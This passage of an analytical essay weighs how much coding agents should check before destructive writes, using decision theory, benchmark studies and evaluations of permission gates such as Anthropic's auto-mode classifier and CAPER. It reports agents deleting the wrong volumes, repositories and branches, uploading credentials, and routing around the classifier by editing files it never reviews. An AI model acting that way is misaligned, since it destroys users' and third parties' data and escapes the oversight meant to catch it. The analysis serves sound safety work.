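| Completion gate that asks for an early recheck | +4.8 points | +4.1 points | 1.13 to 1.20 times |
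| Review by a separate model | +5.9 to +9.5 points | +3.9 to +6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The best of the rejecting gates raised the share of Terminal-Bench tasks solved from 55.1% to 61.1%, or six more per 100 tasks, but cost 60 to 76% more. Each additional solution therefore costs roughly six times as much as an ordinary one. That may still be worth paying if a solved task is valuable enough, but Zhang and colleagues recommend against having agents recheck their own work at the end, because a separate reviewer improves results at least as much for less money.

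Their results only partly support checking less. Extra checking usually helped, and runs with reminders during the work often cost less than runs without them, perhaps because the agent found mistakes before building on them. But the models checked little to begin with, running a recognisable check after only 6% to 14% of the turns in which they edited files. OpenAI describes Astra as already thorough in its testing, so the same reminders might help it less.

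More checking can also do damage when the check itself changes something. In one Terminal-Bench task, Qwen3.7-Max had instructions to verify its work and deleted a repository to prepare for another test. This removed a script needed for deployment, so the agent failed the task. In another run of the same task, Kimi-K2.7-Code responded to a recheck by publishing test content and left it in place. A read-only check could not have caused either failure, and both models passed the task without the extra instructions.

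### Looking at the target

The three studies mostly measure how often agents reread code and retest their own changes. Looking up an unfamiliar volume before deleting it is different, because it gives the agent information it has never had. An agent could follow all seven rules from Hu, Jiang and colleagues and still look up the volume, since nothing in its context would tell it what the volume was for.

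In a small experiment, Weinberger and Hozez told agents to work efficiently, open more files only when the evidence required it, and stop as soon as they met the task's requirements. On clearly specified tasks, this instruction saved effort or made no difference, and it didn't reduce success. But one task had an ambiguous description, and the missing details were in a requirements file elsewhere in the project. With the instruction, Sonnet 5 failed the hidden tests in three of five runs because it never opened that file. Without the instruction, it passed all five. The visible tests passed even in the failed runs, so the agent had no error to repair. Five runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that an agent can skip a file it needs and get no warning.

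The benchmarks also can't measure damage to real systems, the loss that worries people most, because each run uses a disposable copy of a project and the worst result is a failed task. In the combination where the seven rules saved the most, the average cost of a task fell from about 64 cents to 37 cents. If similar rules led an agent to skip checks on real systems, one additional $10,000 loss in every 37,500 tasks would cancel the whole saving. Hu, Jiang and colleagues measured that saving on 200 tasks, and even a much larger benchmark would probably miss a loss that rare.

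## The case for matching checks to the possible loss

An agent that checks everything wastes effort on edits that cost ten cents to undo, while one that checks little risks a mistaken deletion that costs $10,000. Developers can avoid both problems by having the agent check more when the possible loss is larger. Decision theory offers a way to work out how quickly checking should increase with the possible loss.

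### What information is worth

*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) covers choices under uncertainty where people can gather evidence first. In one example, someone has to pick between two agricultural processes. One yields a known profit, and the profit from the other depends on a quantity that the person can measure, at a cost for each measurement. The person has to decide how many measurements to take, if any.

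To value a measurement before making it, Raiffa and Schlaifer consider every result it could give. For each result, they work out which choice would then be best, and how much better it would be than the choice the person would have made without measuring. The expected value of the information is the average of these improvements, weighted by how likely each result is. A result that leaves the choice unchanged adds nothing to the average. So if an agent would delete the old test volume whatever was on its tag, reading the tag is worth nothing.

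Howard (1966) is the other standard source for this idea, and researchers now apply it to agents. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide whether a question is worth the user's effort. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as an agent works by giving agents incomplete instructions and supplying the missing detail at different points in the task. On one tool-use benchmark, agents that learned the goal 10% of the way through had a 78% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Agents that learned it 70% of the way through had a 39% chance, about the same as agents that never learned it. The samples were small, with 5 to 28 tasks for each kind of missing detail.

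The late answers came after the agents had already built on a wrong assumption. Information can also come too late when an agent deletes a volume, and the cutoff is more abrupt. Facts about the volume are fully useful until the agent sends the command and almost useless a moment later.

Thinking also uses time, and in 1991 Russell and Wefald applied similar accounting to a computer program's own reasoning. Furcy (1999), in *Do the right thing*, summarises their aim as designing agents that act as well as possible with limited computing resources. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3*, explains that under their proposed rule, the value of a computation is how much it improves the action the program finally takes, minus the loss from the time it uses. The program keeps running the most valuable computation available until none has a positive value, and then it acts. A language-model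 agent can compare reading a file with reasoning for longer about one it has already read, because both use tokens and time.

### A perfect check

Let p be the chance that a write is wrong, G the gain if it is right, and L the loss if it is wrong. Assume for now that the agent has usable estimates of all three. If it writes without checking, its expected payoff is

B = (1−p)G − pL

Leaving the volume alone pays nothing, so without a check the agent should write if B is positive and do nothing otherwise.

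A perfect check stops every wrong write and no correct one. An agent that has one writes only when the write is right, which pays (1−p)G on average. If B is positive, the agent would have written anyway, so the check saves it the expected loss, pL. If B is negative, the agent would have done nothing, so the check lets it complete a task it would otherwise have abandoned, and that is worth (1−p)G. The worth of a perfect check is therefore the smaller of the two:

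min(pL, (1−p)G)

Raiffa and Schlaifer reach the same limit through what they call opportunity loss, the difference between a choice's payoff and the payoff of the best choice in hindsight. Writing has an expected opportunity loss of pL, and doing nothing has one of (1−p)G. Someone choosing without evidence takes the option with the smaller expected loss. Even perfect evidence can't save more than that loss, so nobody should spend more than that on evidence.

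Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that deleting the test volume saves the company $50 and there is a 1% chance that it is the wrong volume. The value of a perfect check rises with L, the loss from deleting the wrong volume, until L reaches $4,950, where the check is worth $49.50. Beyond that point the value stays the same, so a perfect check is worth no more when the possible loss is $10 million than when it is $5,000.

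The check is worth only $49.50, even with $10 million at stake, because an agent that couldn't check wouldn't delete the volume. The company would go on paying for a disk it doesn't need, so the check is worth only the $50 task it makes possible. The simple arithmetic behind checking every write, which compares a one-cent check with a $10,000 deletion, assumes that the agent would otherwise go ahead. That assumption fits many agents, including the one at PocketOS, but a sensible agent can choose not to act.

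The ceiling on a check's value depends on what the task is worth. If the shop is offline because its disks are full, and deleting the volume would bring the shop back online, G might be $20,000 and a check could be worth up to $19,800. An hour's investigation would then make sense, though it would be far too much for the $50 clean-up.

Some of these quantities aren't measured in dollars, such as a user's annoyance at having to answer a question. Raiffa and Schlaifer suggest asking how much the decision maker would pay to avoid the annoyance, and subtracting that amount. A developer could price an interruption this way and include the amount in c, the cost of a check.

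### A check that can be wrong

A real check lets through a share m of wrong writes, its miss rate, and stops a share f of correct ones, its false-alarm rate. If the agent writes only when the check passes, its expected payoff before paying for the check is

A = (1−p)(1−f)G − pmL

The agent can still ignore the result and write anyway, which pays B, or do nothing, which pays 0. With the check it can have the best of the three, and without it the better of B and 0. So the check is worth

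max(A, B, 0) − max(B, 0)

and the agent should make it if this exceeds c. The table uses the same $50 task and 1% chance of error, with a check that misses 10% of wrong writes and stops 4% of correct ones.

| Loss if the deletion is wrong (L) | Payoff from writing without a check (B) | Payoff from writing only if the check passes (A) | Worth of this check | Worth of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
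| $10 | $49.40 | $47.51 | $0 | $0.10 |
| $1,000 | $39.50 | $46.52 | $7.02 | $10.00 |
| $4,950 | $0 | $42.57 | $42.57 | $49.50 |
| $10,000 | −$50.50 | $37.52 | $37.52 | $49.50 |
| $100,000 | −$950.50 | −$52.48 | $0 | $49.50 |

The imperfect check is worth using only when the possible loss is between $220 and $47,520. Below that range, its false alarms cost more than the errors it catches. Above it, the expected loss from the wrong deletions it misses exceeds the value of the task, so the agent should leave the volume alone even if the check finds no problem. A perfect check would still be worth $49.50 there.

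The formula can overstate the loss from a false alarm, because it assumes that a stopped write never happens and the whole $50 is lost. The agent can often try again, as it can after a refusal by Althoubi's verifier, so a false alarm adds only one step. If the agent can clear up a false alarm for a few cents, the check becomes useful at much lower stakes.

### How many checks

One imperfect check may leave too much risk, so the agent can add more. To see how many it should make, suppose that false alarms do no harm and that each check misses 10% of the wrong writes that reach it, independently of the other checks.

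A wrong write gets past n−1 checks with probability m^(n−1). The next check catches a share 1−m of the wrong writes that remain, so for an agent that intends to write if everything passes, the nth check is worth

p · m^(n−1) · (1−m) · L

The agent should keep checking as long as this is at least c. Each check is worth only m times as much as the one before, so the value falls quickly. Solving for n gives the best number of checks, which is the largest whole number no greater than

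1 + log(p(1−m)L / c) / log(1/m)

The best number of checks grows with the logarithm of the possible loss. When each check has a 10% chance of missing a problem, a loss ten times as large justifies one more check. If the calculated number is less than one, the agent shouldn't check at all.

Suppose p = 1%, m = 10% and a check costs five cents. If a wrong deletion would cost $10, the first check is worth nine cents and the second less than one cent, so the agent should make one check. If it would cost $10,000, the first four checks are worth $90, $9, 90 cents and nine cents. A fifth would be worth less than a cent, so the agent should stop at four. For a $1 million loss, it should make six.

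When the possible loss grows 100,000-fold, from $10 to $1 million, spending on checks rises only from five cents to 30. This weakens the case for both of the simpler rules. Running a long list of checks before every $10 write wastes money, and skipping checks before a $1 million write saves only 30 cents. Using poor checks doesn't change the pattern much. With a miss rate of 50%, the agent should make ten checks before the $10,000 deletion, for a total of 50 cents.

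The rule also works with rough estimates. An agent that thinks the $10,000 volume is worth $1,000 makes three checks instead of four, which costs it four cents on average. But an agent that mistakes the volume for a worthless scratch disk makes no checks, and its expected loss is $100.

When the possible loss is large, the agent has to judge the checks as a group. Before a $1 million deletion, one passed check still leaves an expected loss of $1,000. That is far more than the $50 task is worth, so the agent wouldn't delete the volume and the check would have achieved nothing. A second check leaves $100, which is still too much, and a third leaves $10, which is less than the gain. An agent that considered the checks one at a time, and ran each only if it would change the decision, wouldn't run any. Assuming that the program will act after one more step, a simplification that Liu lists from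 Russell and Wefald, leads to this mistake. The agent can avoid it by working out the best number of checks and comparing the whole plan with doing nothing. Here six checks cost 30 cents and leave an expected loss of one cent, so the plan is worth about $49.19.

### Errors that no check finds

The logarithmic rule assumes that checks miss problems independently of each other, but checks on the same system often don't. Suppose the accounts program connects to the "test" volume on the last day of each month to read old orders. The tag says "test" because someone created the volume for a test. On an ordinary day, no service is attached, and nobody has written to the volume for a year. The documentation doesn't mention the accounts program. All these checks give reassuring results because none of them looks at a record of the monthly job.

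A second check is worth less if it shares even some of the first one's misses. If it repeats 90% of them, it is worth $1 instead of $9 before a $10,000 deletion. Reading the same tag a second time is worth nothing unless the tag has changed. The best second check is one that would fail for a different reason. For example, the agent could search the accounts program's configuration for the volume's ID.

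If 1% of wrong writes pass every check available to the agent and the other 99% behave as before, the best numbers of checks are still one, four and six, but the remaining loss is very different.

| Loss if the deletion is wrong | Best number of checks | Expected loss left if misses are independent | Expected loss left if 1% of wrong writes pass every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 1 | $0.01 | $0.01 |
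| $10,000 | 4 | $0.01 | $1.01 |
| $1 million | 6 | $0.01 | about $100 |

If the possible loss is $1 million, the expected loss after six checks is still about twice the gain from the task. More checks wouldn't help, because the chance of a wrong write that no check can find is still 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. For a $50 task, the agent shouldn't make the deletion based only on its own checks if the possible loss exceeds roughly $490,000.

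The agent has three options. One is to make the deletion reversible, for instance by copying the volume elsewhere and restoring the copy once to confirm that it works. If a wrong deletion then costs $1,000 of downtime instead of $1 million, the remaining expected loss falls from $100 to ten cents. If one restoration in 1,000 fails, that adds another ten cents. A backup also helps with errors that no check finds, because it reduces the damage from a wrong deletion whatever the cause. But the copy has to survive the deletion, and as far as PocketOS could tell, its backups had not.

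The agent can also ask the developer, who may know about the monthly job or may have had a different volume in mind. Suppose a question costs $5 of the developer's time and catches 90% of the errors that the agent's checks can't find. The remaining loss falls to about $10, and the deletion is then worth about $34 after all costs. With $10,000 at stake, the same question would save only about 90 cents, so the agent shouldn't ask it. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) add in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of agents that take the initiative, that a question has no value as information if no possible answer would change the agent's beliefs, its permission or the value of its later actions. Asking a developer who would say yes to anything therefore has no such value.

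The agent can instead stop, which forfeits the $50 but risks nothing. It can still act later, and in Tang and colleagues' model the value of staying silent includes this option to observe more first. An agent that leaves the volume in place until the end of the month will see the accounts program connect to it, at the cost of one more month's storage.

### Probabilities nobody has measured

Critics can object that the formulas need a value for p, and nobody knows the chance of a rare disaster. An agent that has deleted 1,000 volumes without an error has shown that errors are uncommon, but not whether the rate is one in 1,000 or one in a million.

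Raiffa and Schlaifer show that after a run of trials with no failures, the estimated failure rate depends heavily on what the decision maker assumed beforehand. For 1,000 clean deletions, three of the assumptions they consider give very different estimates. The last column gives the best number of five-cent checks to run before a $10,000 deletion, with a 10% miss rate.

| Assumption before any deletions | Estimated chance that the next one is wrong | Best number of checks |
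|---|---|---|
| Every error rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | about 1 in 1,000 | 3 |
| The rate is probably very close to 0% or very close to 100% | about 1 in 100,000 | 1 |
| Errors most likely never happen | about 1 in 25 million | 0 |

Raiffa and Schlaifer call choosing the best possible starting estimate a "vital and unavoidable responsibility" of the decision maker when the question is whether to gather evidence at all. A fixed rule doesn't remove that responsibility. A developer who requires four checks before every deletion has in effect decided that a fifth isn't worth making, which is a judgement about p and L even if nobody wrote down the numbers.

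The objection also matters less than it seems for the number of checks. The first two estimates differ by a factor of 100, but they lead to three checks and one check, which differ in cost by ten cents. An agent that always uses the more cautious estimate therefore wastes very little money.

The objection is much stronger when the agent has to decide whether to write at all. The expected loss that remains after checking is proportional to the share of errors that no check can find, so a mistake in estimating that share changes the estimated loss by the same factor. If the share is 0.1% instead of 1%, the expected loss from the $1 million deletion is $10 instead of $100, and the agent should go ahead. The agent can't learn the share from its own checks, because these errors pass them, and people discover the errors only after the damage. An agent facing a very large loss therefore has a good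 reason to prefer a tested backup to a calculation.

### Losses that nobody can pay

Expected value assumes that enough gains can make up for any loss. If a write gains $150 and has one chance in 10,000 of losing $1 million, its expected payoff is about $50, so maximising expected value means making it as often as possible. Suppose a company with $200,000 in the bank makes 1,000 such writes. Its expected profit is about $50,000, but there is also a 9.5% chance that at least one goes wrong and bankrupts it, after which it can't earn back the loss on later writes.

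The fault lies in an assumption that Raiffa and Schlaifer state openly. Money can replace usefulness in the calculation only if an extra dollar matters equally across the whole range of possible outcomes. That is nearly true when the possible loss is $10, but not when it is more than everything the company owns.

One repair is to count a ruinous loss as more than its dollar amount. If the company treats a $1 million loss as a $100 million loss, the best number of checks rises only from six to eight. But the expected loss from errors that no check finds rises from $100 to $10,000, so the company would refuse the write unless it expected to gain more than that. Counting ruin this way therefore affects which writes the agent may make far more than how many checks it runs.

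Tang and colleagues use a limit instead of a price. Their model allows an action only if the chance of a loss above a severe threshold is below a fixed maximum. If the company sets the threshold at $200,000 and the maximum at one in a million, the write above fails the test however much the company would gain, because its chance of a severe loss is 100 times the maximum.

A limit has its own weaknesses. A maximum of zero would forbid nearly every write, since almost none is perfectly safe. Someone therefore has to choose a positive number, and that choice decides how much useful work the agent gives up. Tang and colleagues also apply the limit to each action separately, but a thousand actions that each just meet a limit of one in a million have a combined chance of ruin of about one in 1,000. The company would do better to decide how much risk of ruin it accepts in a year and divide that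 among the writes it expects to make. Below the threshold, it can go back to using expected value. This combination is better than expected value alone because it uses expected value only for the losses that it describes well.

### Losses that fall on other people

The developer who wants the volume deleted receives the $50, but if the volume holds the shop's orders, much of the loss falls on customers who never spoke to the agent. At PocketOS, neither the rental companies nor the people who arrived to collect their rental cars had any part in the decision.

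An agent that counts only its user's losses will check too little and go ahead too often. Suppose the $1 million loss consists of $10,000 for the shop and $990,000 for its customers. If the agent counts only the shop's share, it makes four checks, finds a remaining expected loss of about $1 and deletes the volume. If it counts the full $1 million, it makes six checks and refuses. The formulas work correctly in both cases, but the agent has to start with the right L, which is easy to get wrong. The utility function of Tang and colleagues, for example, has terms for the task, the user's long-term benefit, interruptions, questions, failed actions and privacy, but none specifically for people other than the user.

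The customers' losses must be included, but some critics would say that isn't enough. People can object to someone gambling with their data even when the gamble is good on average, because they didn't agree to it and won't share the gain. Changing the value of L can't account for that objection.

Tang and colleagues handle permission separately for a related reason. They argue that a lack of permission can't be treated as a penalty that a large enough benefit outweighs. Their agent keeps a record of what it may act on, for what purpose and until when, and only a verified grant or withdrawal of consent can change the record. If the agent doesn't know whether it has permission, it can't act, but it may ask. On this view, an instruction to delete a test volume gives no permission to delete a live one, and the agent may not weigh the chance that it has misidentified the volume against the $50.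 Permission rules determine who may accept that risk, but the agent still has to estimate it. It can never be entirely sure which volume it is dealing with, so it needs some standard for how sure is enough.

### The same small risk many times over

Suppose an agent runs four checks before deleting a volume, 1% of its errors escape every check, and a wrong deletion costs $10,000. A company that makes one such deletion a day can expect to lose a volume about once in 27 years, so it will probably never see the problem. If agents around the world make a million such deletions a day, about 100 go wrong daily, at a total cost of around $1 million.

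If each loss is separate and affordable, a deletion worth making once is worth making a million times, and the number of checks that suits one user suits all of them. The million deletions also gain about $49.5 million a day. A fifth check on each would cost $50,000 a day and save about $9,000.

Agents' mistakes may not be independent, because many agents run on the same few models and use the same tools. If a cloud provider changes the meaning of a label, every agent that relies on the label can make the same mistake at about the same time. The average loss per write might be no higher than before, but the losses would arrive together, when the people who restore data are already busy with other cases. A backup service that can recover 100 volumes a day may not manage 100,000. An estimate of L that assumes quick recovery would then be too low for every agent.

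Scale also changes which remedies are worth paying for. Suppose a cloud provider could spend $100,000 on a change that halves the errors checks miss, such as requiring the name of the environment with every delete request. For the company with one deletion a day, this would save about 50 cents a day and take more than 500 years to pay for itself. Across a million deletions a day, it would save about $500,000 a day and pay for itself within five hours. No single user has a reason to buy the change, and an agent can't make it from inside a task, but the provider or the company that builds the agent can. Those companies also see enough failures to measure p, which a single user can only guess.

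## The case for putting the check outside the agent

An agent that matches its checks to the stakes has to estimate the stakes itself. If it mistakes a live volume for a scratch disk, it will conclude that it doesn't need to check anything. Some developers therefore give the decision to a gate outside the agent, such as a person or a second model.

Agents are bad at judging when they need to check, partly because developers train them to finish tasks. OpenAI blamed GPT-5.6 Sol's deletions on its eagerness to finish, and Anthropic has found the same habit in its models. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from an internal incident log of agents going further than the user intended. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches from a remote code repository, another uploaded an engineer's login token to a computing cluster, and a third tried to change the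 structure of a production database.

A gate outside the agent can stop a dangerous write whatever caused it. The causes Anthropic lists are eagerness, honest mistakes about what a write will affect, instructions planted by an attacker, and a model pursuing its own goal. A separate gate also still runs its checks when an attacker who controls the agent makes it skip its own.

A gate is also less likely to make the same mistakes as the agent. A gate that doesn't rely on the agent's wrong belief about a volume may catch an error that the agent's own checks would miss.

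### Asking the user

The most obvious outside check is the user. Claude Code originally asked for approval before most commands and edits. In Anthropic's first count, users approved 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

Users approved 97% of the commands. Anthropic accepts that most of these were probably fine, but suspects that many users approve out of habit, a problem known as approval fatigue. Users do seem to be more attentive to bigger questions, since they reject 39% of the task plans Claude Code shows them.

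To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for.

Testers refused only 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%). Anthropic's classifier, the model that replaces the user in auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers blocked about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts, while the classifier did equally well throughout the session. Testers stopped only six commands that the classifier allowed, so having both review every command would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

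Anthropic tested its own product and reported the results in a post announcing that the product would become the default. Real users might also do better than the testers, who were working on other people's code and risked nothing of their own. The post gives no false-alarm rate for this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% comes from comparing different people. Those who had already got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

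Even so, real users would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the classifier, and many no longer review commands. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts turned off.

Anthropic also graded real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for their riskiest work. In addition, a model did the grading, and the sample leaves out any harm that the safety systems failed to flag.

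### How auto mode works

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions use it by default on every plan.

In auto mode, Claude Code generally lets read-only actions run freely. It also lets the agent edit most files in the project folder, because version control keeps a history of the edits that someone can review later. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.

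The classifier works in two stages. A fast first pass outputs only yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. If it would block the action, a second pass reasons step by step before deciding. The agent receives the reason for any block and usually looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

A false alarm usually leads to one retry rather than the loss of the whole task. But according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so more depends on the classifier.

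### How often the classifier is wrong

In March 2026, Anthropic published error rates for its classifier. The full classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of 10,000 tool calls made while Anthropic employees worked. It also let through 17%, or about nine, of 52 overeager actions that an employee had refused or that someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

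In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't give it permission to overwrite the project's history.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently and found much higher error rates. They wrote 128 requests for four kinds of maintenance work: cancelling jobs, deleting stored files, restarting services and removing old branches. They deliberately left it unclear what the agent was allowed to change. In one scenario, the agent was allowed to cancel job-dev-4812-a but had to leave job-dev-4812-s alone.

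| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: 52 real overeager actions and 10,000 real tool calls | 17% | 0.4% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: the 160 actions that reached the classifier | 70.3% | 31.9% |
| Ji and colleagues, April: all 253 actions that changed something | 81.0% | not comparable |
| Anthropic, August: the dangerous commands shown to testers | 11% | not reported |

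Differences between the samples explain much of the gap. Most of the 10,000 real calls were routine, so there was little reason to stop them. Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions had already caught someone's attention, so they were probably more conspicuous than average. Ji and colleagues wrote requests where the right answer depended on small differences between targets, and they describe their result as coming from a different workload, not as contradicting Anthropic's.

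The classifier also never received 36.8% of the actions in the test. When the expected command wasn't available, agents often edited the file that recorded which jobs or stored objects existed, and the classifier doesn't check edits to files in the project folder. On tasks that involved deleting stored files, auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions.

The classifier tended to respond to an action's size rather than to whether the user had authorised it. It often flagged commands that deleted several branches at once but rarely flagged one that deleted a single wrong branch. In the riskier scenarios, it stopped more harmless actions but still missed 74.7% of the dangerous ones.

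The test used only one agent model, ran each request once with simulated tools, and relied on another model to judge most of the results. Agents also retried blocked commands one at a time, which inflated the number of false alarms. Anthropic has changed the classifier since April, giving it more information about the environment after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples. Its miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%.

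Whether the gate is worth having depends on which of these error rates applies. In the earlier example of a $50 deletion with a 1% chance of being wrong, the gate is useful at Anthropic's March rates when the possible loss is between about $24 and $29,000. At the rates Ji and colleagues found for actions the classifier reviewed, it isn't useful for a loss of any size if each false alarm means losing the whole task. If the user can clear a false alarm for a few cents, it is useful for losses up to about $7,000.

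### More detailed rules

Developers can improve a gate by telling it more precisely what to look for. Beno (2026) tested this in a November study, *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, which compared 22 decision models and two general language models as gates for coding agents. A decision model receives a description of a situation and a list of questions, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text.

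GPT-6 wrote 2,643 synthetic tool calls and labelled them against 28 rules, such as whether a call permanently deletes data. Claude Opus 5.5 then labelled them again without access to the first labels. Beno set aside 1,108 of the calls for the final test.

With only a one-sentence definition of each rule, the decision model Jev 1.14 recognised 89.3% of the hazards but interrupted 30.6% of harmless actions. Each rule was wrong only about 2.5% of the time, but the gate applied 23 rules to every action, and one false alarm was enough to interrupt. Adding examples and counterexamples to each rule raised detection to 98.2% and cut interruptions to 4.8%, or 12 of 252 harmless actions. On 16 new scenarios, Jev detected 95.6% of hazards and interrupted four of 60 harmless actions. It typically answered in 0.12 seconds and cost 46 cents per thousand requests.

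A gate this fast and cheap could review every write. But Beno works for Agent Approve, the company building the gate, and models wrote and labelled all the test cases. The detection rate also measures whether the gate recognises what a command does, which is easier than predicting whether the user would regret it. A gate that flags every permanent deletion gets credit for flagging the deletion of an empty scratch disk. The user wouldn't need that interruption, but the 4.8% excludes it because that figure covers only actions that broke no rule.

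### What the classifier doesn't receive

A gate that reads only the request and the command has no information about what is on a volume. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode has this limitation. The requests that Claude Code itself sends to the classifier include the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except read-only lookups such as file reads. They don't include the results of any tool calls. In some sessions, Anthropic's servers do the review instead, and this description doesn't cover those sessions.

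Anthropic left the results out because a file or web page may contain instructions that an attacker wrote to mislead the classifier. Anthropic also removes the agent's own messages, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. Leaving them out keeps the classifier independent of the agent, but the classifier then lacks the facts the agent has found.

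Suppose the agent lists the company's volumes, finds one with "test" in its name and sends a command to delete it by its ID, vol-31. The classifier has the developer's request to clear out the old test volume and the command naming vol-31, but not the list that connects them. By default, auto mode blocks the deletion of a stored resource that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name, so it may stop the agent even if vol-31 is the right volume. If the developer replies "yes, delete vol-31", the classifier can treat that as specific permission and allow the command. But nothing in this exchange shows the classifier or the developer whether the live shop also uses the volume.

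The classifier can therefore judge whether the user authorised an action, but usually not whether something hidden in the environment makes it dangerous. It would probably have stopped the PocketOS agent, which used a token from an unrelated file to delete a volume nobody had mentioned. It would help much less if a developer asked for a volume to be deleted but was wrong about what it held. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, warns that the classifier may let risky actions through when it doesn't have enough context about the environment.

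Anthropic has made an exception for one common hazard, commands that would discard unsaved changes to code. Before such a command runs, Claude Code uses a read-only command to check for unsaved changes and gives the classifier the result. The program around the agent makes this check every time, even if the agent sees no need for it. Developers can attach similar notes to other results, but they have to decide in advance which facts matter.

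The classifier can also lose the same information as the agent. If a user says "don't deploy until I've reviewed this" and Claude Code drops that message when it summarises the session, neither the agent nor the classifier has it. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

### Running the command first

A gate could look at what a command does before deciding whether to allow it. Wu, Chen and colleagues built such a gate for shell commands, called CAPER, in *Shall We Approve?* (2026). The agent works in an isolated container without network access. CAPER takes a snapshot of the container, runs the command and records which files changed, which connections the command attempted and whether it read any passwords or keys. A separate model compares this report with the user's request. If the model approves, the container keeps the changes. If it refuses, CAPER restores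 the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

A command's effects can reveal a danger that its text does not. For example, a command to remove a project's temporary build files may also delete its source code if the project's build instructions include that step.

Wu and colleagues made 102 tasks to test the gate. In each, a harmless-looking command runs a tool that also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task also had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking that version was a mistake.

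| Gate | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | none |
| Auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| CAPER's approver, given only the conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, with the approver model's own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| CAPER, with the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

When the approver wasn't shown the observed effects, it could avoid most of the harm only by also blocking most of the safe twins. Auto mode blocked few harmful actions and few safe twins. Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on GPT-5.6 Luna, so that row tests auto mode's design but not the model Anthropic uses.

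The comparison between CAPER and YoloFS, an earlier system, tests whether the agent should decide to keep or undo a command's changes. YoloFS shows the agent a summary of the files each command changed and leaves the agent to undo any damage. In Claude Code, 35.3% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm with YoloFS, compared with 6.9% with CAPER. The agent never undid anything in 36 of the 102 YoloFS runs, and 33 of those ended in harm. Both systems detected the same file changes, so the agent usually failed because it didn't act on the evidence. CAPER also had the advantage of deciding before the changes became permanent.

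CAPER adds little delay. Its approver typically took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report, and running the command in the sandbox added about half a second when the gate allowed the command. But restoring the snapshot recovers only files inside the container. Deleting a volume at a cloud provider takes a network request, which the sandbox blocks, so the report would show that the agent had tried to contact the provider, but not that the volume held the shop's orders.

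### Making mistakes easier to undo

The cloud provider has more information about its own volumes than CAPER can get. It can offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without carrying it out. For a deletion, the report could list the volume's environment, the services attached to it, the time of the last write and the backups that would disappear with it. The gate, whether a person or a model, would then have more than an ID to judge. The report would still miss a monthly job that the provider doesn't know about, and it could go out of date before the real command runs. CAPER avoids the gap between the dry run and the real command by running the command only once and keeping the result.

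A provider can also delay the deletion itself, as Railway now does for 48 hours. A delay helps even when everyone has approved deleting the wrong volume, because people can still catch the mistake afterward. It works best if the volume goes offline immediately while the data stays recoverable. If the volume stayed connected until the delay ended, people might not notice the mistake until the data was permanently gone. Even with the volume offline, 48 hours would usually be too short to reveal that a monthly job depends on it.

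Backups also lower the stakes, provided they survive the deletion. PocketOS lost the backups it kept on the deleted volume. The agent's credentials shouldn't let it delete the backups or skip the waiting period. Otherwise, an agent that tries to get past obstacles could remove the protection along with the data.

Unlike additional checks, these measures work even if the agent, the user and the classifier are all wrong in the same way. But someone still has to check that a mistake can be undone. Auto mode lets the agent edit project files without review, on the assumption that the edits can be undone. Ji and colleagues point out that relying on later review makes less sense during an automated session, when no one may be reading the edits. If another program acts on an edited file before anyone notices, restoring the file doesn't reverse what that program did.

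A provider or company can test recovery on a schedule, so that agents don't have to investigate it before each write. If a weekly test that restores a backup costs $20 and covers 100 risky deletions, it adds 20 cents to each deletion and finds a broken backup within a week instead of on the day someone needs it. Some writes can't be undone, however. On the SABER tasks, YoloFS left slightly more harm than no gate, 21.2% against 19.7%, which Wu and colleagues attribute to passwords and keys that agents had already sent out and couldn't recall.

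## Can an agent judge the stakes before it looks?

An agent that matches its checks to the possible loss has to estimate that loss before it decides whether to check. But the loss from deleting the wrong volume depends on what the volume holds, and the agent learns that by checking.

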